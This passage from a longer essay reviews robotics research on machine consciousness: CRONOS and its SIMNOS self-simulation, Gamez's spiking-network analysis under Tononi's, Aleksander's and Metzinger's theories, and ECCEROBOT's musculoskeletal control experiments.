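
In the experiment, the robot had to knock down an object standing on a table. It tried out movements in SIMNOS instead of on the object, used its sensory system to evaluate the rendered outcomes, and performed a movement once it found a suitable one. This suggests that it stopped at the first movement that was good enough, without looking for the best one. That fits Holland's argument about control, which only required the robot to find a fairly good action.

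Marques and colleagues call the implementation successful, but their abstract gives no number of trials or success rate. The abstract of the 2009 article, which covers experiments on simulated and real robots, including the "extremely complex" humanoid, gives neither. Without these figures, the success is hard to interpret. If a third of random swings would knock the object over, one fallen object would be little evidence that the method works, unlike thirty in a row.

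The 2008 abstract also doesn't describe how the robot came up with movements to try. If each of SIMNOS's 41 muscles had just two possible settings, there would be 2⁴¹ combinations, or about 2.2 trillion. At two seconds each, testing them all would take about 140,000 years. The robot must have searched a much smaller set of movements or had a good method for finding promising ones. If an engineer picked twenty arm swings that were all roughly suitable, much of the intelligence came from the engineer.

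Simulation was not obviously necessary for this task. Holland's condition was that simulating should achieve enough more than reacting to justify the extra resources it takes. An object on a table is an easy target, since almost any firm contact high enough up will do, and if the robot misses, somebody can put the object back for another try. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes between Skinnerian creatures, which try actions out and repeat the ones that work, and Popperian creatures, which can first reject bad actions in an internal model. CRONOS acted as a Popperian creature here, but a Skinnerian robot would probably have mastered the task in an afternoon.

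The experiment was still an advance on testing in simulation alone. In the typical test described in the 2008 framework, one physics-based simulated robot stands in for the real one and uses another as its internal model. If the two are identical, the predictions are bound to be right, and the test can only show whether the procedure works. On CRONOS, the predictions could be wrong because simulated sensors and motors differ from real ones, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. A robot made of hand-moulded plastic and shock cord is also hard to simulate accurately. If movements found in SIMNOS worked on CRONOS, the simulation was accurate enough for knocking things over, though picking up a full cup would have been a much harder test.

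Mel's MURPHY and the other early robots that *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator* describes had already planned with internal simulators or inner models. The achievement at Essex was to do this with a body so hard to predict and a model that represented it in detail.

### What the engineers supplied

Holland, Knight and Newcombe designed SIMNOS's bones, joints and springs, and adjusted its damping to match the robot. They also separated the robot from its surroundings in advance, though Holland and Goodman had once hoped a robot's model would make that separation itself. Nothing in the published abstracts suggests that CRONOS learned any of this, or that it corrected the model when a movement went wrong. Feedback from real movements could have been used to calibrate the simulation. In the invented example, one failed push would have been enough to show that the hand was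 too low.

The experimenters also set the goal. CRONOS could find out how to knock an object over, but it didn't have to decide whether that was better than picking the object up or leaving it alone to save power. In Holland's terms this was the easy case, because the goal was a specific state and there was no long mission to judge actions by.

CRONOS used SIMNOS only to try out movements in advance. Continuous tracking of the real body, which is the better candidate for Metzinger's transparency, was part of the SLAM plan.

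Marques and colleagues cautiously suggest that the self-model at the core of consciousness may have first evolved because it was useful, for example in helping animals choose actions, and that CRONOS could now be used to study how a self-model might develop further. This is plausible enough as a research plan. But if self-models did evolve for choosing actions, the first animals to have them may have had no experiences, and CRONOS would be at that stage at best.

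### A year late

Holland had hoped for much more. In the 2007 paper, *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*, he was still writing about what could be studied "when the system is completed". He later told Evans-Pughe that the project had been as difficult as expected. Besides the robot and the internal model, the team had needed a way for the robot to look at the world, put things into the model, manipulate it and make decisions. By his account, they were not ready to turn the robot loose and see "what it did and what it preferred doing" until about 2008, the year of the knock-down report.

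It is not clear that CRONOS had yet tried out actions in simulation. In the same interview, Holland talked about what would happen "when we get the system running reliably", with CRONOS moving around freely and SIMNOS running inside it and considering alternative strategies. Evans-Pughe reports no trial in which the robot chose its own activities. Holland said the engineering had presented no insurmountable obstacles. He was continuing the work on imagination with Hugo Marques, then a PhD student, and looking for more support.

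Seeing what the robot preferred would also have required giving it more than one aim. If V rewards only a fallen bottle, a robot left to itself will knock over bottles until none are left, and observers will learn little about its character. The designers could have given it several competing aims, such as saving power, avoiding damage and looking at unfamiliar objects. Its behaviour might then have surprised them, because they couldn't easily work out in advance how these aims would balance in a particular room. Even so, a surprising preference would not be evidence of experience, for the same reason that a surprising move by a chess program isn't.

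Holland also wanted to add episodic memory, which is memory for particular events, such as knocking over a bottle last Tuesday. In *Functional embodied imagination and episodic memory*, Holland and Marques (2009) considered how they might extend their architectures to provide it. They started from the finding that people partly construct their memories of events, using processes closely related to imagination.

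The robot could use SIMNOS to do something similar. It could store where the bottle stood and which commands it sent to its muscles, then rerun the simulation to remember what happened. This would take up very little space compared with a video. But if the robot remembered the middle push from the invented example this way, the bottle would fall over in its memory, although it had really only slid across the table. To avoid that, the robot would also have to store what really happened. It could then compare that record with the simulation and find out that its model was wrong.

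## Looking for signs of consciousness in the system

CRONOS had no language, so nobody could ask it what imagining a falling bottle was like, and its behaviour couldn't settle the question either. In his thesis, Gamez proposed instead to identify a machine's internal states, work out what each one represents, and use theories of consciousness to predict which of them the machine experiences. He called this synthetic phenomenology, after the philosophical tradition that describes human experience from a first-person perspective.

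Other researchers used the term differently. Jordan, who coined it in 1998, meant producing experiences artificially. Chrisley and Parthemore used a robot to specify the contents of experiences that ordinary language is too clumsy to describe. Their robot learned what it would see if it turned its eye to each position, and they plotted these expectations as a picture of its visual experience. The picture shows what the robot expects, much as Holland and Goodman's map showed what their Khepera had stored, but it doesn't show whether the robot experiences anything.

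Gamez's method still depends partly on behaviour. The theories he used are about people, and researchers find out what people are conscious of mainly from what those people say and do. He accepted this and presented his results as predictions, which researchers might test if they ever built robots that could report their experiences.

### A network that looks for red

Gamez wanted to control CRONOS, but its software interface wasn't ready in time, so he used SIMNOS as the robot. He fixed its head and body in front of a red cube and a blue cube, so that its eye could see only one at a time. A spiking neural network, whose simulated units communicate by brief pulses as biological neurons do, turned the eye. It had 17,544 neurons and 698,625 connections, in ten layers:

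| Layer | Neurons | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Input | 8,192 | Receives red and blue from the eye, in separate halves |
| Red Sensorimotor | 4,096 | Combines red input with eye commands |
| Blue Sensorimotor | 4,096 | Combines blue input with eye commands |
| Motor Cortex | 400 | Picks an eye position at random and holds it |
| Motor Integration | 25 | Has one neuron for each combination of pan and tilt |
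| Eye Pan | 5 | Passes on the sideways part of the command |
| Eye Tilt | 5 | Passes on the up-and-down part |
| Motor Output | 675 | Sets the lengths of SIMNOS's muscles |
| Emotion | 25 | Switches on for red and off for blue |
| Inhibition | 25 | Cuts the network off from the eye when Emotion is off |

More than 90% of the neurons dealt with vision. The names of the neuron groups are only loose analogies, and Gamez did not claim that his 400 "Motor Cortex" neurons accurately modelled a real motor cortex.

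He ran the network on SpikeStream, a simulator he wrote because no existing one suited the job. It could handle up to 100,000 neurons and exchange spikes with a robot over a computer network. Each simulated neuron adds up the weights of its incoming spikes and fires if the total, which decays over time, passes a threshold. SpikeStream saves time by updating only the neurons that have just received a spike.

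Training took 50 seconds of simulated time. Motor Cortex moved the eye at random, and a delayed copy of each command reached the two sensorimotor layers at the same time as the resulting view. A learning rule strengthened the connections from the command to the neurons that were active then and weakened its connections to the others. After training, the network had a small forward model, in which a command alone could activate roughly the pattern that the eye would see from the commanded position.

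Gamez then let the trained network control the eye:

1. The eye wanders until a blue object comes into view.
2. Blue activity switches Emotion off, which allows Inhibition to become active. Inhibition blocks both the input from the eye and the commands to it.
3. Motor Cortex goes on picking positions at random, and the sensorimotor layers produce the view they predict for each one.
4. When a predicted view contains red, Emotion switches on and silences Inhibition, and the eye moves to that position.

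This was a slow way to choose among 25 positions, often taking more than five simulated seconds. The imagined views were reasonably close to the real ones, though the patches of colour were often too large and sometimes several appeared at once.

Gamez also ran the network five times for 100 simulated seconds without imagination and five times for 100 seconds with it. Imagination substantially reduced the activity in the blue half of Vision Input. But part of that reduction was automatic, because Inhibition blocks Vision Input while the eye is still pointing at the blue cube. Gamez pointed out that a robot using this method to avoid looking at the sun would burn out its retina. He also wasn't sure that the network would do better than a reflex that jerked the eye away to a random spot, unless there were many blue objects.

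The network had a simple kind of functional imagination, since it predicted the results of possible eye movements and used the predictions to choose one. But it had no model of the arms, the spine or the body as a whole. SIMNOS, which was supposed to be CRONOS's self-model, was here just the body that the network controlled. Any conclusion about this network's consciousness therefore applies only to a small eye controller, and not to the loop in which CRONOS used SIMNOS to try out ways of knocking over an object. That loop is much closer to the subject of Holland's argument.

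### What the neurons represented

Gamez defined a mental state as any state of the part of a system being analysed for consciousness. In this network, he counted each firing of a neuron as a mental state. A mental state represents something if it has a systematic connection with other mental states or with the system's inputs or outputs. These definitions assume almost nothing about consciousness. Under them, even a stone that vibrates after a blow has a state that represents the blow.

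To find the connections, he fired a random 20% of the neurons in one layer at each time step, and calculated how much information each of them shared with each neuron in other layers. The shared, or mutual, information between X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A neuron that fires 20% of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so this was the most that two neurons could share in the test.

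When Gamez put noise into Vision Input, both sensorimotor layers came close to this maximum. They also shared information with Motor Integration, after a delay of twelve time steps. Emotion shared no information with Vision Input above his threshold of 0.1, although red activates it. Gamez thought this was probably because Emotion sustains its own activity once it has started. If so, it resembles a mood more than a feeling about a particular object.

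Gamez recorded the results in XML, a format that labels each piece of data, because he thought English would be misleading. Saying that a robot sees daffodils when it has a state that responds to yellow light attributes far too much to it. Saying that it detects light of 590 nm is accurate, but leaves out any experience. He therefore gave a human description, such as "Red / blue visual input", along with the wavelengths. He suspected that files like this were the best description of a machine's experience we would ever get, although they would give a reader very little idea of what it was like to be the machine.

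### Three theories of consciousness

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, the conscious part of a system is the group of elements that integrates the most information, as measured by Φ. An analyst applying his theory can ignore what the elements are for, so they don't have to decide whether a layer really represents emotions.

Igor Aleksander, a researcher in machine consciousness, used introspection to arrive at five "axioms", or mechanisms he considered minimally necessary for consciousness. The most important is depiction, in which neurons combine sensory information with muscle positions, so that an object seems to be out there in the world. Some neurons in monkeys work this way, responding to a small visual stimulus only when the eyes point in a particular direction. Aleksander's other axioms are imagination, attention, volition (choosing what to do next) and emotion.

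Gamez took the eleven constraints from Metzinger's theory. Three of them, transparency, integration into one coherent state and a sense of the present moment, are together enough for the simplest possible conscious experience. Gamez left out most of Metzinger's account of the self-model because he considered it less relevant to his thesis. That is understandable for a network that moves an eye, but Holland needed the self-model more than any other part of the theory.

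Gamez designed the network around Aleksander's axioms to make it more likely to be conscious, so it would not be surprising if Aleksander's theory implied that some of it was. Tononi's theory was a more independent test, because its predictions depend very little on what a network does.

### Calculating Φ

In the version of Tononi's theory that Gamez used, which Tononi and Olaf Sporns had published in 2003, the calculation of Φ for a group of elements goes like this:

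1. Split the group into two parts, A and B.
2. Make A behave completely at random, so that its entropy is as high as possible, and measure the information it shares with B. Since the randomness comes from A, anything they share must be an effect of A on B.
3. Do the same with B random, and add the two results. The sum is the effective information between A and B.
4. Repeat this for every possible split. Φ is the effective information across the weakest one.

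To compare the splits fairly and find the weakest, the analyst divides each split's result by the maximum entropy of A or of B, whichever is lower. Φ is the weakest split's result before this division.

Take two units that can each be on or off, and suppose that each copies the other. There is only one way to split them. When A switches on and off at random, its entropy is 1 bit. B copies it, so B's entropy is also 1 bit. But the pair has only two possible combinations, both on or both off, so their joint entropy is 1 bit as well. The shared information is

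1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit

The other direction gives another bit, so Φ = 2 bits.

Now suppose that the units have no connection and each switches at random. Each still has an entropy of 1 bit, but all four combinations are equally likely, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. The shared information is

1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits

in both directions, and Φ = 0.

If two copying pairs aren't connected to each other, the weakest split is between the pairs, where the effective information is zero. The group of four therefore has a Φ of 0, while each pair has a Φ of 2 bits. Tononi calls a group a complex if its Φ is above zero and it isn't part of a larger group with a higher Φ. He claims that the complex with the highest Φ, the main complex, is the conscious part of the system. A copying pair on its own would then have a tiny amount of consciousness, which some people will take as a reason to reject the theory.

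The method quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Each neuron can be in A, in B or in neither, so n neurons give roughly 3ⁿ/2 cases to check, or about 1.7 billion for 20 neurons. Gamez estimated that a full analysis of his network would take around 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ years on his equipment.

He and Newcombe therefore grew each complex from a single neuron. They added connected neurons, keeping those that raised Φ and removing those that lowered it, until no connected neuron raised it further. To save more time, Gamez tested only some of the possible splits and limited the size of the groups. The size limit may have excluded larger groups with a higher Φ, because every group he grew from a neuron in Inhibition reached the limit of 150 neurons. If so, the search could have missed the main complex and so placed the consciousness in the wrong part of the network.

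Gamez also calculated Φ from the connection weights alone, replacing the spiking neurons with continuous variables and random noise. He counted inhibitory connections as positive, because they carry information too. This Φ measures how strongly groups of neurons could affect one another, leaving out their thresholds, delays and current activity.

### Where the theories disagreed

When Gamez applied the three theories, each placed consciousness in different parts of the network. He later published the analysis based on Tononi's theory separately, in *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states of a spiking neural network* (Gamez, 2010). There he formally defined the theory and predicted how consciousness would be distributed at each time step of the recorded activity.

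A sample record in the Gamez thesis shows how a single neuron can get three different scores. The neuron shares information with both visual input and motor output, and it belongs to a cluster with a Φ of about 75. It scores 0.99 on Aleksander's theory, which equals its shared information with motor output, and 75 on Metzinger's, which equals the Φ of its cluster. It scores 0 on Tononi's, which is possible because a neuron outside the main complex doesn't count as conscious, however well integrated its own cluster is. These numbers only illustrate the file format, and one of the values for shared information is slightly over 1 bit, which is more than two on-off neurons can share.

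The noise tests point to another reason for disagreement. Only the two sensorimotor layers responded both to vision and to eye commands, so they are the obvious place to look for depiction in Aleksander's sense. Φ does not measure these responses, so a group of neurons could have the highest Φ in the network without representing any feature of the world.

The experiment couldn't show which theory was right, because the network couldn't report experiences to compare with the predictions. Gamez mainly wanted to demonstrate that such an analysis was possible, and he succeeded. But each prediction is conditional: "if this theory is true, these neurons are conscious now". Someone who gives Tononi's theory a 10% chance of being true should give at most a 10% chance to a prediction that depends entirely on it.

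Gamez could not say how much consciousness any theory implied, because nobody had calibrated the measures on normal waking humans. A cluster with a Φ of 75 would be astonishing if a waking person's brain had a Φ of 80 by his method, but negligible if the person's Φ were ten billion. Calibrating Φ exactly would require calculating it for a human brain, and even an eye controller with 17,544 neurons was far too large for that calculation.

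The value of Φ also depends on the analyst's assumptions. For two neurons that connect to each other with weights of 0.5, Gamez's formulas give a Φ of about 21.6 if the background noise is 0.00001, which he calls typical. If the noise is 0.001, Φ falls to about 12.4, although the connections are the same.

Tononi and his colleagues have since revised the theory considerably. In the version Gamez used, a silent network has the same Φ as a busy one with the same connections. Later versions calculate Φ for the state a system is in, based on what that state implies about the system's past and future states. Two unconnected units still have a Φ of zero, but other values can't be converted from the old version to the new, so anyone who wanted Φ values for Gamez's network under the current theory would have to recalculate them.

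The revisions also change what an analyst should measure. Tononi and his colleagues later argued that consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical hardware, not on the neurons that a program simulates. On this view, Gamez should have analysed the two computers running SpikeStream. The view also implies that ordinary digital computers integrate very little information, whatever they simulate, so his network could have almost no consciousness even if its calculated Φ were high.

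### Rating the hardware

Gamez dealt with the question of hardware separately, because he believed no experiment could settle it. Suppose a surgeon replaces part of a woman's brain with a chip that does exactly the same job. She would behave as before and say that her experience hadn't changed. But she would say this even if the chip had removed some of her experience, because it sends the same signals to the parts of her brain that control speech. People can be badly wrong about their own experiences. Patients with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind but claim to see perfectly.

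Gamez counted material, size and speed among the features whose connection with consciousness nobody can test. He devised an ordinal scale that ranks machines by how far people would judge such features to count for or against consciousness. He presented an earlier version at the 2005 AISB symposium as an "ordinal probability scale", but had dropped "probability" from the name by 2008.

A machine gets a weight of 1 for each feature it shares with the human brain, and a lower weight, down to 0.1, where it differs. For his own network, Gamez used these weights:

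| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| About the size of a brain | 1 |
| Runs about ten times slower than a brain | 0.55 |
| Neurons in a biological structure | 1 |
| Neurons simulated by computer code | 0.1 |
| Only some functions active at the same time | 0.55 |
| Digital | 0.1 |
| No simulation of molecules, atoms and ions | 0.1 |

The product is about 0.0003, which put the network 111th of the 192 positions on the scale. The final rating is

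rating = 1 − (position − 1)/192 = 1 − 110/192 ≈ 0.43

The ratings only rank machines, so a rating of 0.43 doesn't mean a 43% chance of being conscious, and a machine rated 0.8 isn't twice as likely to be conscious as one rated 0.4. If consciousness fades gradually as machines become less like brains, the scale ranks them by how conscious people would judge them to be. If it stops suddenly at some point, the scale ranks them by how likely people would think they are to be conscious at all.

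Gamez admitted that he had chosen the weights in a "subjective and somewhat arbitrary" way, and hoped that surveys would improve them. At least one result looks wrong. In the philosopher Ned Block's version of the thought experiment that Torrance started from, the huge population is China's, and its people communicate by radio. Gamez rated this population at 0.745, but rated Lucy, a robot with simulated neurons in a brain-like structure, at only 0.505. Few people would agree with that ranking, so a scale that predicts their judgements should probably have put the population lower.

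The scale also applies only to machines that already behave like something people agree is conscious. In the most demanding version, the machine would have to pass for a human for 70 years. Gamez rated existing machines as if they had reached the required standard, but his own network, which turned one eye towards a red cube, fell far short of it. Its rating of 0.43 therefore applies to a hypothetical machine that works in the same way but can do much more.

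## ECCEROBOT and the turn to movement control

CRONOS moved very naturally, but nobody could control it precisely. Its successor, ECCEROBOT, was mainly an attempt to solve that problem. The project ran from 2009 to 2011 with about €3 million in funding. Holland coordinated it, Knight's company built the robots, and the other partners were universities in Munich, Zurich and Belgrade.

The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, is titled *Anthropomimetic robot with the inner human body structure and mechanisms*. It lists three goals: to build an anthropomimetic robot, to characterise its dynamics and control it, and then to use its human-like characteristics "to produce some human-like cognitive features". The entry doesn't mention consciousness.

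CRONOS had been much more ambitious than ECCEROBOT. According to Evans-Pughe, its team had hoped to see what happened when SIMNOS began to "imagine" actions by itself. In ECCEROBOT, a physics-based internal model was just one of three approaches to control, alongside classical control theory and strategies based on the robot's sensing and movement. A robot with "human-like cognitive features" would fall into Gamez's category MC2, which doesn't require it to experience anything.

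Evans-Pughe reported in February 2009 that the team would reuse the modelling strategy and much of the software from CRONOS, but would now concentrate on predicting and controlling movement precisely. Holland still intended to return to machine consciousness at the end of the project, with better models.

The three goals also depended on one another. Marques and colleagues reasoned that a human-like body would interact with its surroundings in a human-like way and would need control systems similar to the brain's. Those systems would affect what the robot could learn about the world, and so how it thought. If this is right, nobody could test the third goal properly before achieving the second. According to CORDIS, there were no established methods for controlling such robots, or even for describing how they moved.

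### Four torsos

On its home page, the ECCEROBOT project promised "the first truly anthropomimetic robot", although CRONOS already existed. In *Toward Anthropomimetic Robotics*, the project's summary paper, Wittmeier, Alessandro and colleagues (2013) also acknowledge that the University of Tokyo had built three musculoskeletal robots, Kenta, Kotaro and Kojiro. These had legs and stood about 140 cm tall, but were so complex that they had yet to produce significant results on motor control. The ECCEROBOT partners also wanted a walking robot but settled for torsos.

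ECCE-1 was CRONOS with repairs and more sensors. Its right shoulder was a conventional design, with three hinges at right angles and five motors. Its left shoulder had a collarbone and a shoulder blade, which muscles and ligaments held against the ribs, and it needed nine motors. Marques and colleagues wanted to compare the two designs, but Wittmeier and colleagues report no such comparison.

The shoulder blade matters because the upper arm can rise only to about 90 degrees from the side before it meets an arch of bone. To lift the arm higher, a person also has to rotate the shoulder blade. A robot with a fixed shoulder can avoid this problem, but researchers can't use such a robot to study how people solve it.

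ECCE-2, completed in 2010, had a more complex neck and head but no sensors for control. The University of Zurich says it was nicknamed Max, after its many maxon motors, and appeared at that year's Hannover trade fair. Its movements in the ECCEROBOT videos came from "prescripted muscle actions", meaning motor commands chosen beforehand. ECCE-3, finished in 2011, was a test bed for a more detailed spine and had a force sensor on every tendon.

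ECCE-4 combined these improvements. It had 54 motors, a detailed spine and a shoulder girdle with six degrees of freedom, and it stood on a mobile base. Each motor unit had four sensors:

- a force sensor where the tendon met the bone
- a current sensor in the motor's electronics
- an encoder, which measured how much line the motor had wound in
- a potentiometer, which gave the absolute position of the spindle, so that nobody had to recalibrate the encoder each time

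These sensors correspond roughly to those in human muscles. People also have sensors in their joints, but the builders left these out because a ball joint has no single axis for mounting an angle sensor. The robot therefore had to estimate its posture from the motors and tendons, and the lack of joint sensors later caused most of the trouble in testing the controllers.

### Fitting a model to a real arm

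The ECCEROBOT simulation used Bullet Physics, an engine originally written for computer games, where SIMNOS had used PhysX. The Munich group added a model of the motors and tendons and called the result CALIPER. They worked out the shapes of Knight's hand-moulded bones from scale photographs corrected with laser scans, then replaced most of the shapes with cylinders and other simple solids. They estimated each bone's mass from its volume and the density of the plastic.

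For each muscle, CALIPER calculates how far the elastic cord is stretched:

e = L_T − L_K − L_R

where L_T is the distance from the motor to the bone, L_K the length of kite line between them and L_R the resting length of the cord. If the motor winds in 2 cm of line while the joint stays still, the cord stretches by another 2 cm. With an illustrative stiffness of 5,000 N/m, this adds 100 N to the pull. If e is negative, the tendon is slack and the force is zero.

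The simplest tendon in the simulator is a straight line, which can pass through a bone. Wittmeier and colleagues also tried a flexible tendon that collided with the skeleton, but it was slow and sometimes made the simulation unstable. They kept the straight lines and added invisible spheres for the tendons to wrap around.

Even with all this measurement, the model was very inaccurate. When the group copied line lengths from a physical test arm into its simulation, the simulated elbow angle differed from the real one by an average of 32.9 degrees, and the shoulder angle by 35.7 degrees. If the hand is 60 cm from the shoulder, a shoulder error of that size puts it about 37 cm out of place. SIMNOS may have been more accurate, but careful measurement of this kind of robot can still produce a poor self-model.

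The test arm had 11 muscles, a ball joint at the shoulder and a hinge at the elbow. For each muscle, the group adjusted nine numbers: three coordinates for each end of the tendon, the initial length of the line, the stiffness of the cord and the radius of the spindle. The radius needed adjusting because line piles up on the spindle as it winds. If the radius grows from 5 mm to 6 mm, each turn pulls in about 6 mm more line.

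They fitted the resulting 99 numbers with an evolution strategy, a search by random variation and selection:

1. Hold the real arm in 15 postures, and record the line lengths and the joint angles. A motion-capture system with infrared markers measures the angles.
2. Start with six versions of the model and make 36 randomly altered versions from them.
3. Give each altered version the recorded line lengths, let it settle, and measure how far its joint angles are from the real ones.
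4. Keep the best six of the 36 and go back to step 2.

After 250 generations, the average error had fallen to 1.9 degrees at the elbow and 2.5 at the shoulder, a large improvement. A shoulder error of 2.5 degrees moves the same hand by about 2.6 cm, which is still more than the 2 cm error that spoiled the middle push in the invented bottle example.

The fit is less secure than these averages suggest. Four angles describe the arm's posture, so 15 postures supplied about 60 measurements for fitting 99 numbers. Many different sets of numbers could fit those measurements equally well, including some that put tendons in the wrong places. Wittmeier and colleagues therefore tested the model on new postures and found errors of 1.9 and 2.0 degrees. But they had made each new posture by choosing line lengths between those of two neighbouring old ones, so the test didn't cover postures very different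 from the originals. The arm was also at rest each time, and a model that predicts resting postures well might still get friction and momentum wrong during a quick reach.

This was nevertheless an advance on CRONOS, whose builders had adjusted the self-model by hand. An automatic procedure could now correct a self-model using the robot's real postures, but it needed cameras outside the robot, and people still decided which bones and muscles the model should contain.

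### Six controllers, and one that stayed a plan

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain controls a body like this. Some think it sets the muscles so that their elasticity brings the limb to rest in the right place (the equilibrium-point hypothesis), while others think it predicts the forces a movement will need (the internal-model hypothesis). Holland's argument fits the second view better, but Wittmeier and colleagues didn't want to commit to either, and reported six approaches. The table also includes a seventh that the project had planned, search in a physics model.

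| Approach | What it controlled | Where | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force control | One motor and its tendon | Physical robot | Within about 0.24 N of a 40 N target |
| Puller-follower | Hinge joints with opposing motors | One joint, then a system with seven degrees of freedom | "Satisfactory", no error figure |
| Computed force | Arm with 11 muscles | Simulation of the test rig | Close tracking, no error figure |
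| Stored experience with feedback | Arm with seven hinges and 14 motors | Simulation | Hand within 1 mm of the target |
| Learning from twitches | Pendulum with four muscles | Physical test rig | Error generally fell over 20 attempts |
| Reinforcement learning | Torso with about 36 muscles | Simulation | Hand hit the target in 76% of trials |
| Search in a physics model | Whole torso | Planned | None |

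The force controller was the lowest layer. It took about a third of a second to raise the tension in a tendon from 2 N to 40 N. Small electronic units around the robot's body, each responsible for two motors, ran this kind of control 500 times a second, so the central computer could specify a force without working out the voltage. The human spinal cord handles some of this kind of control for the brain.

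The puller-follower scheme came from Belgrade. A joint with two opposing tendons turns according to the difference between their tensions. Tensions of 50 N and 10 N turn it as strongly as 140 N and 100 N, but the second pair wastes a lot of energy. So one motor, the puller, moves the joint, while the other, the follower, keeps just enough tension in its own tendon to stop it from going slack.

The motors have to swap roles when the joint slows down or reverses. The swap makes the tensions oscillate, and a tendon can go slack. Raising the follower's tension prevents this, but keeping it high all the time would lose the energy saving, so the Belgrade engineers raised it only around each swap.

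This worked for one joint. With seven degrees of freedom, each joint disturbed the others and gravity pulled differently in every posture, so the engineers added a correction for gravity and a method designed to tolerate errors in the model. In one test with two joints, the arm took hold of a 0.2 kg object partway through the movement.

Wittmeier and colleagues point out a serious limitation: the scheme can't handle ball joints or muscles that cross more than one joint. Human shoulders are ball joints, and the biceps crosses both the shoulder and the elbow, so the scheme can't control the parts of the robot that made it anthropomimetic. Wittmeier, Jäntsch and colleagues had already observed in *Physics-based Modeling of an Anthropomimetic Robot* that traditional techniques had worked only on small tendon-driven setups made entirely of hinges.

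### From joint angles to muscle forces

Computed force control was designed for the more difficult joints. Industrial robots often use a model of their own mechanics to calculate the turning force, or torque, that each joint needs for a desired movement. A robot with tendons then has to convert these torques into pulls. The conversion depends on how much each tendon's length changes as each joint turns:

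L(q) = ∂l/∂q

where q stands for the joint angles and l for the tendon lengths. The torques are then

τ = −Lᵀf

where f contains the tendon forces. The minus sign is there because a tendon pulls in the direction that shortens it. For example, a tendon that shortens by 3 cm for every radian of elbow movement produces 3 Nm when it pulls with 100 N.

The Munich group had no formula for L, because the bones were handmade and the tendons pressed against them. It trained a neural network to predict tendon lengths from joint angles, then found L by changing each angle slightly and seeing how the predicted lengths changed. The network learned the effects of muscles like the biceps without anyone describing them, which the puller-follower scheme could not have done.

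Eleven muscles can produce the same four torques in infinitely many ways. The controller used the combination with the smallest sum of squared forces, while keeping every tendon above a minimum tension. In simulation, the arm followed its intended path closely even when both joints moved together, and Wittmeier and colleagues called the tracking "impressive". But the method requires the angle and speed of every joint at every moment. For the shoulder, these were available in the simulator but not on the real robot, so in 2013 the group was still preparing a physical test.

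The controller with the smallest reported error first sent many different patterns of voltage to the simulated arm and recorded where the hand ended up. To reach a new target, it found the nearest recorded positions and combined their voltage patterns. This left the hand about 6 mm off in height and 2 mm off in each horizontal direction, and feedback then brought every error below 1 mm. The arm had only hinges, each with its own two motors, so this result gives little evidence of how the controller would perform on an arm with a floating shoulder blade.

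### Learning to reach

An experiment on a real pendulum used twitches, similar to those human babies and adults make in their sleep, to find out what each of the pendulum's four muscles did. The muscles contracted separately at random while a camera below tracked the end of the pendulum. A Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens connections between things that are active together, linked each muscle to the direction the pendulum moved. Two muscles became associated with one direction along the camera's horizontal axis, and the other two with the opposite direction.

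The pendulum then had to reach 25 targets. Its controller only had to learn how strongly to use the muscle groups it had found for each direction, rather than a separate command for every muscle, and it adjusted those strengths after each attempt. The error sometimes rose again, mainly because the pendulum didn't hang in exactly the same place every time. The learning worked on real hardware, but a pendulum with four muscles is much simpler than a torso with 54 motors.

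Alan Diamond and Holland at Sussex worked on controlling a full torso in simulation. Their model of ECCE-2 had a flexible spine, floating shoulder blades and more than 50 degrees of freedom. They placed a bottle at a random position in front of the robot, which had to reach for it without correcting the movement on the way. The robot used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn rewards. It earned rewards for touching the bottle and for bringing its hand close and keeping it there.

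Trying every possible command for every muscle at every moment would take far too long. Diamond and Holland instead used muscle synergies, groups of muscles that act together in fixed proportions. There is evidence that the brain controls muscles partly in this way. In the simplest case, the command to muscle i is

u_i(t) = w_i a(t)

where a(t) is a signal that all the muscles in the group share and w_i is the weight for that muscle. If a movement lasts 50 time steps, controlling 36 muscles separately requires 1,800 numbers. A synergy requires 36 weights and the few numbers that describe the shared signal.

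The robot started with a set of rough movements that the experimenters had made by hand, which it then combined and improved. After enough practice, it hit the bottle in 76% of trials, though it missed high targets more often. It could slow its hand enough for a reliable grasp only in some places. Knocking the bottle over would have counted as success, so the robot had learned roughly the skill CRONOS demonstrated in 2008, but for many positions and with a reported success rate.

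In his doctoral thesis, which Sussex had posted by the end of 2013, Diamond used a larger model with 55 muscles and 88 degrees of freedom. It could reach effectively using just two patterns of muscle activity, one after the other. He found that mixtures of only 13 common fragments could reproduce the learned patterns quite accurately. When the controller used these fragments as its units, it learned the same task faster and performed it better. It did worse on other reaching tasks, especially those that differed most from the original. The fragments therefore worked well for one task but were not yet the general-purpose movements that synergies are supposed to be.

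Diamond and Holland published the reaching work in the journal *Bioinspiration & Biomimetics*, in an article whose title describes the robot as a "full-torso, modelled musculoskeletal robot". The word "modelled" matters because neither the 2013 summary nor the thesis abstract reports a test on a physical torso. Papers on similar bodies, including *Online Learning Feedback Control Considering Hysteresis for Musculoskeletal Structures* (2024), still cite the article.

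These experiments used simulation very differently from how Holland had originally proposed. The robot practised with a simulated torso, so it could miss a bottle thousands of times without damaging its hardware. Once trained, it selected a movement using only the target's position and its stored plans, without first simulating the result. A robot trained this way may not need a self-model when it acts, although its engineers need a very good model of it for the training.

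### The plan to search in simulation

ECCEROBOT's plans still included internal self-simulation. *GPU-Powered Control of a Compliant Humanoid Robot*, a poster that Diamond, Holland and colleagues presented at a computing conference in 2010, describes a faster version of what CRONOS had done with SIMNOS. A camera would capture the shapes of nearby surfaces for the simulation, while the robot's sensors would keep the model of its body up to date. Many copies of the simulation would then test different movements in parallel, and the real motors would carry out the best one.

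The copies had to run faster than real time, so the group planned to use graphics processors, which perform many calculations at once. With twenty copies, each running four times faster than real time, the robot could try out twenty two-second movements in half a second instead of forty seconds. This would let it search again whenever something changed.

The poster reports no trials. Its method isn't among the six in the 2013 summary, where Wittmeier and colleagues still describe using their simulator as an internal model as a future possibility. The approach closest to Holland's theory therefore had the fewest reported results.

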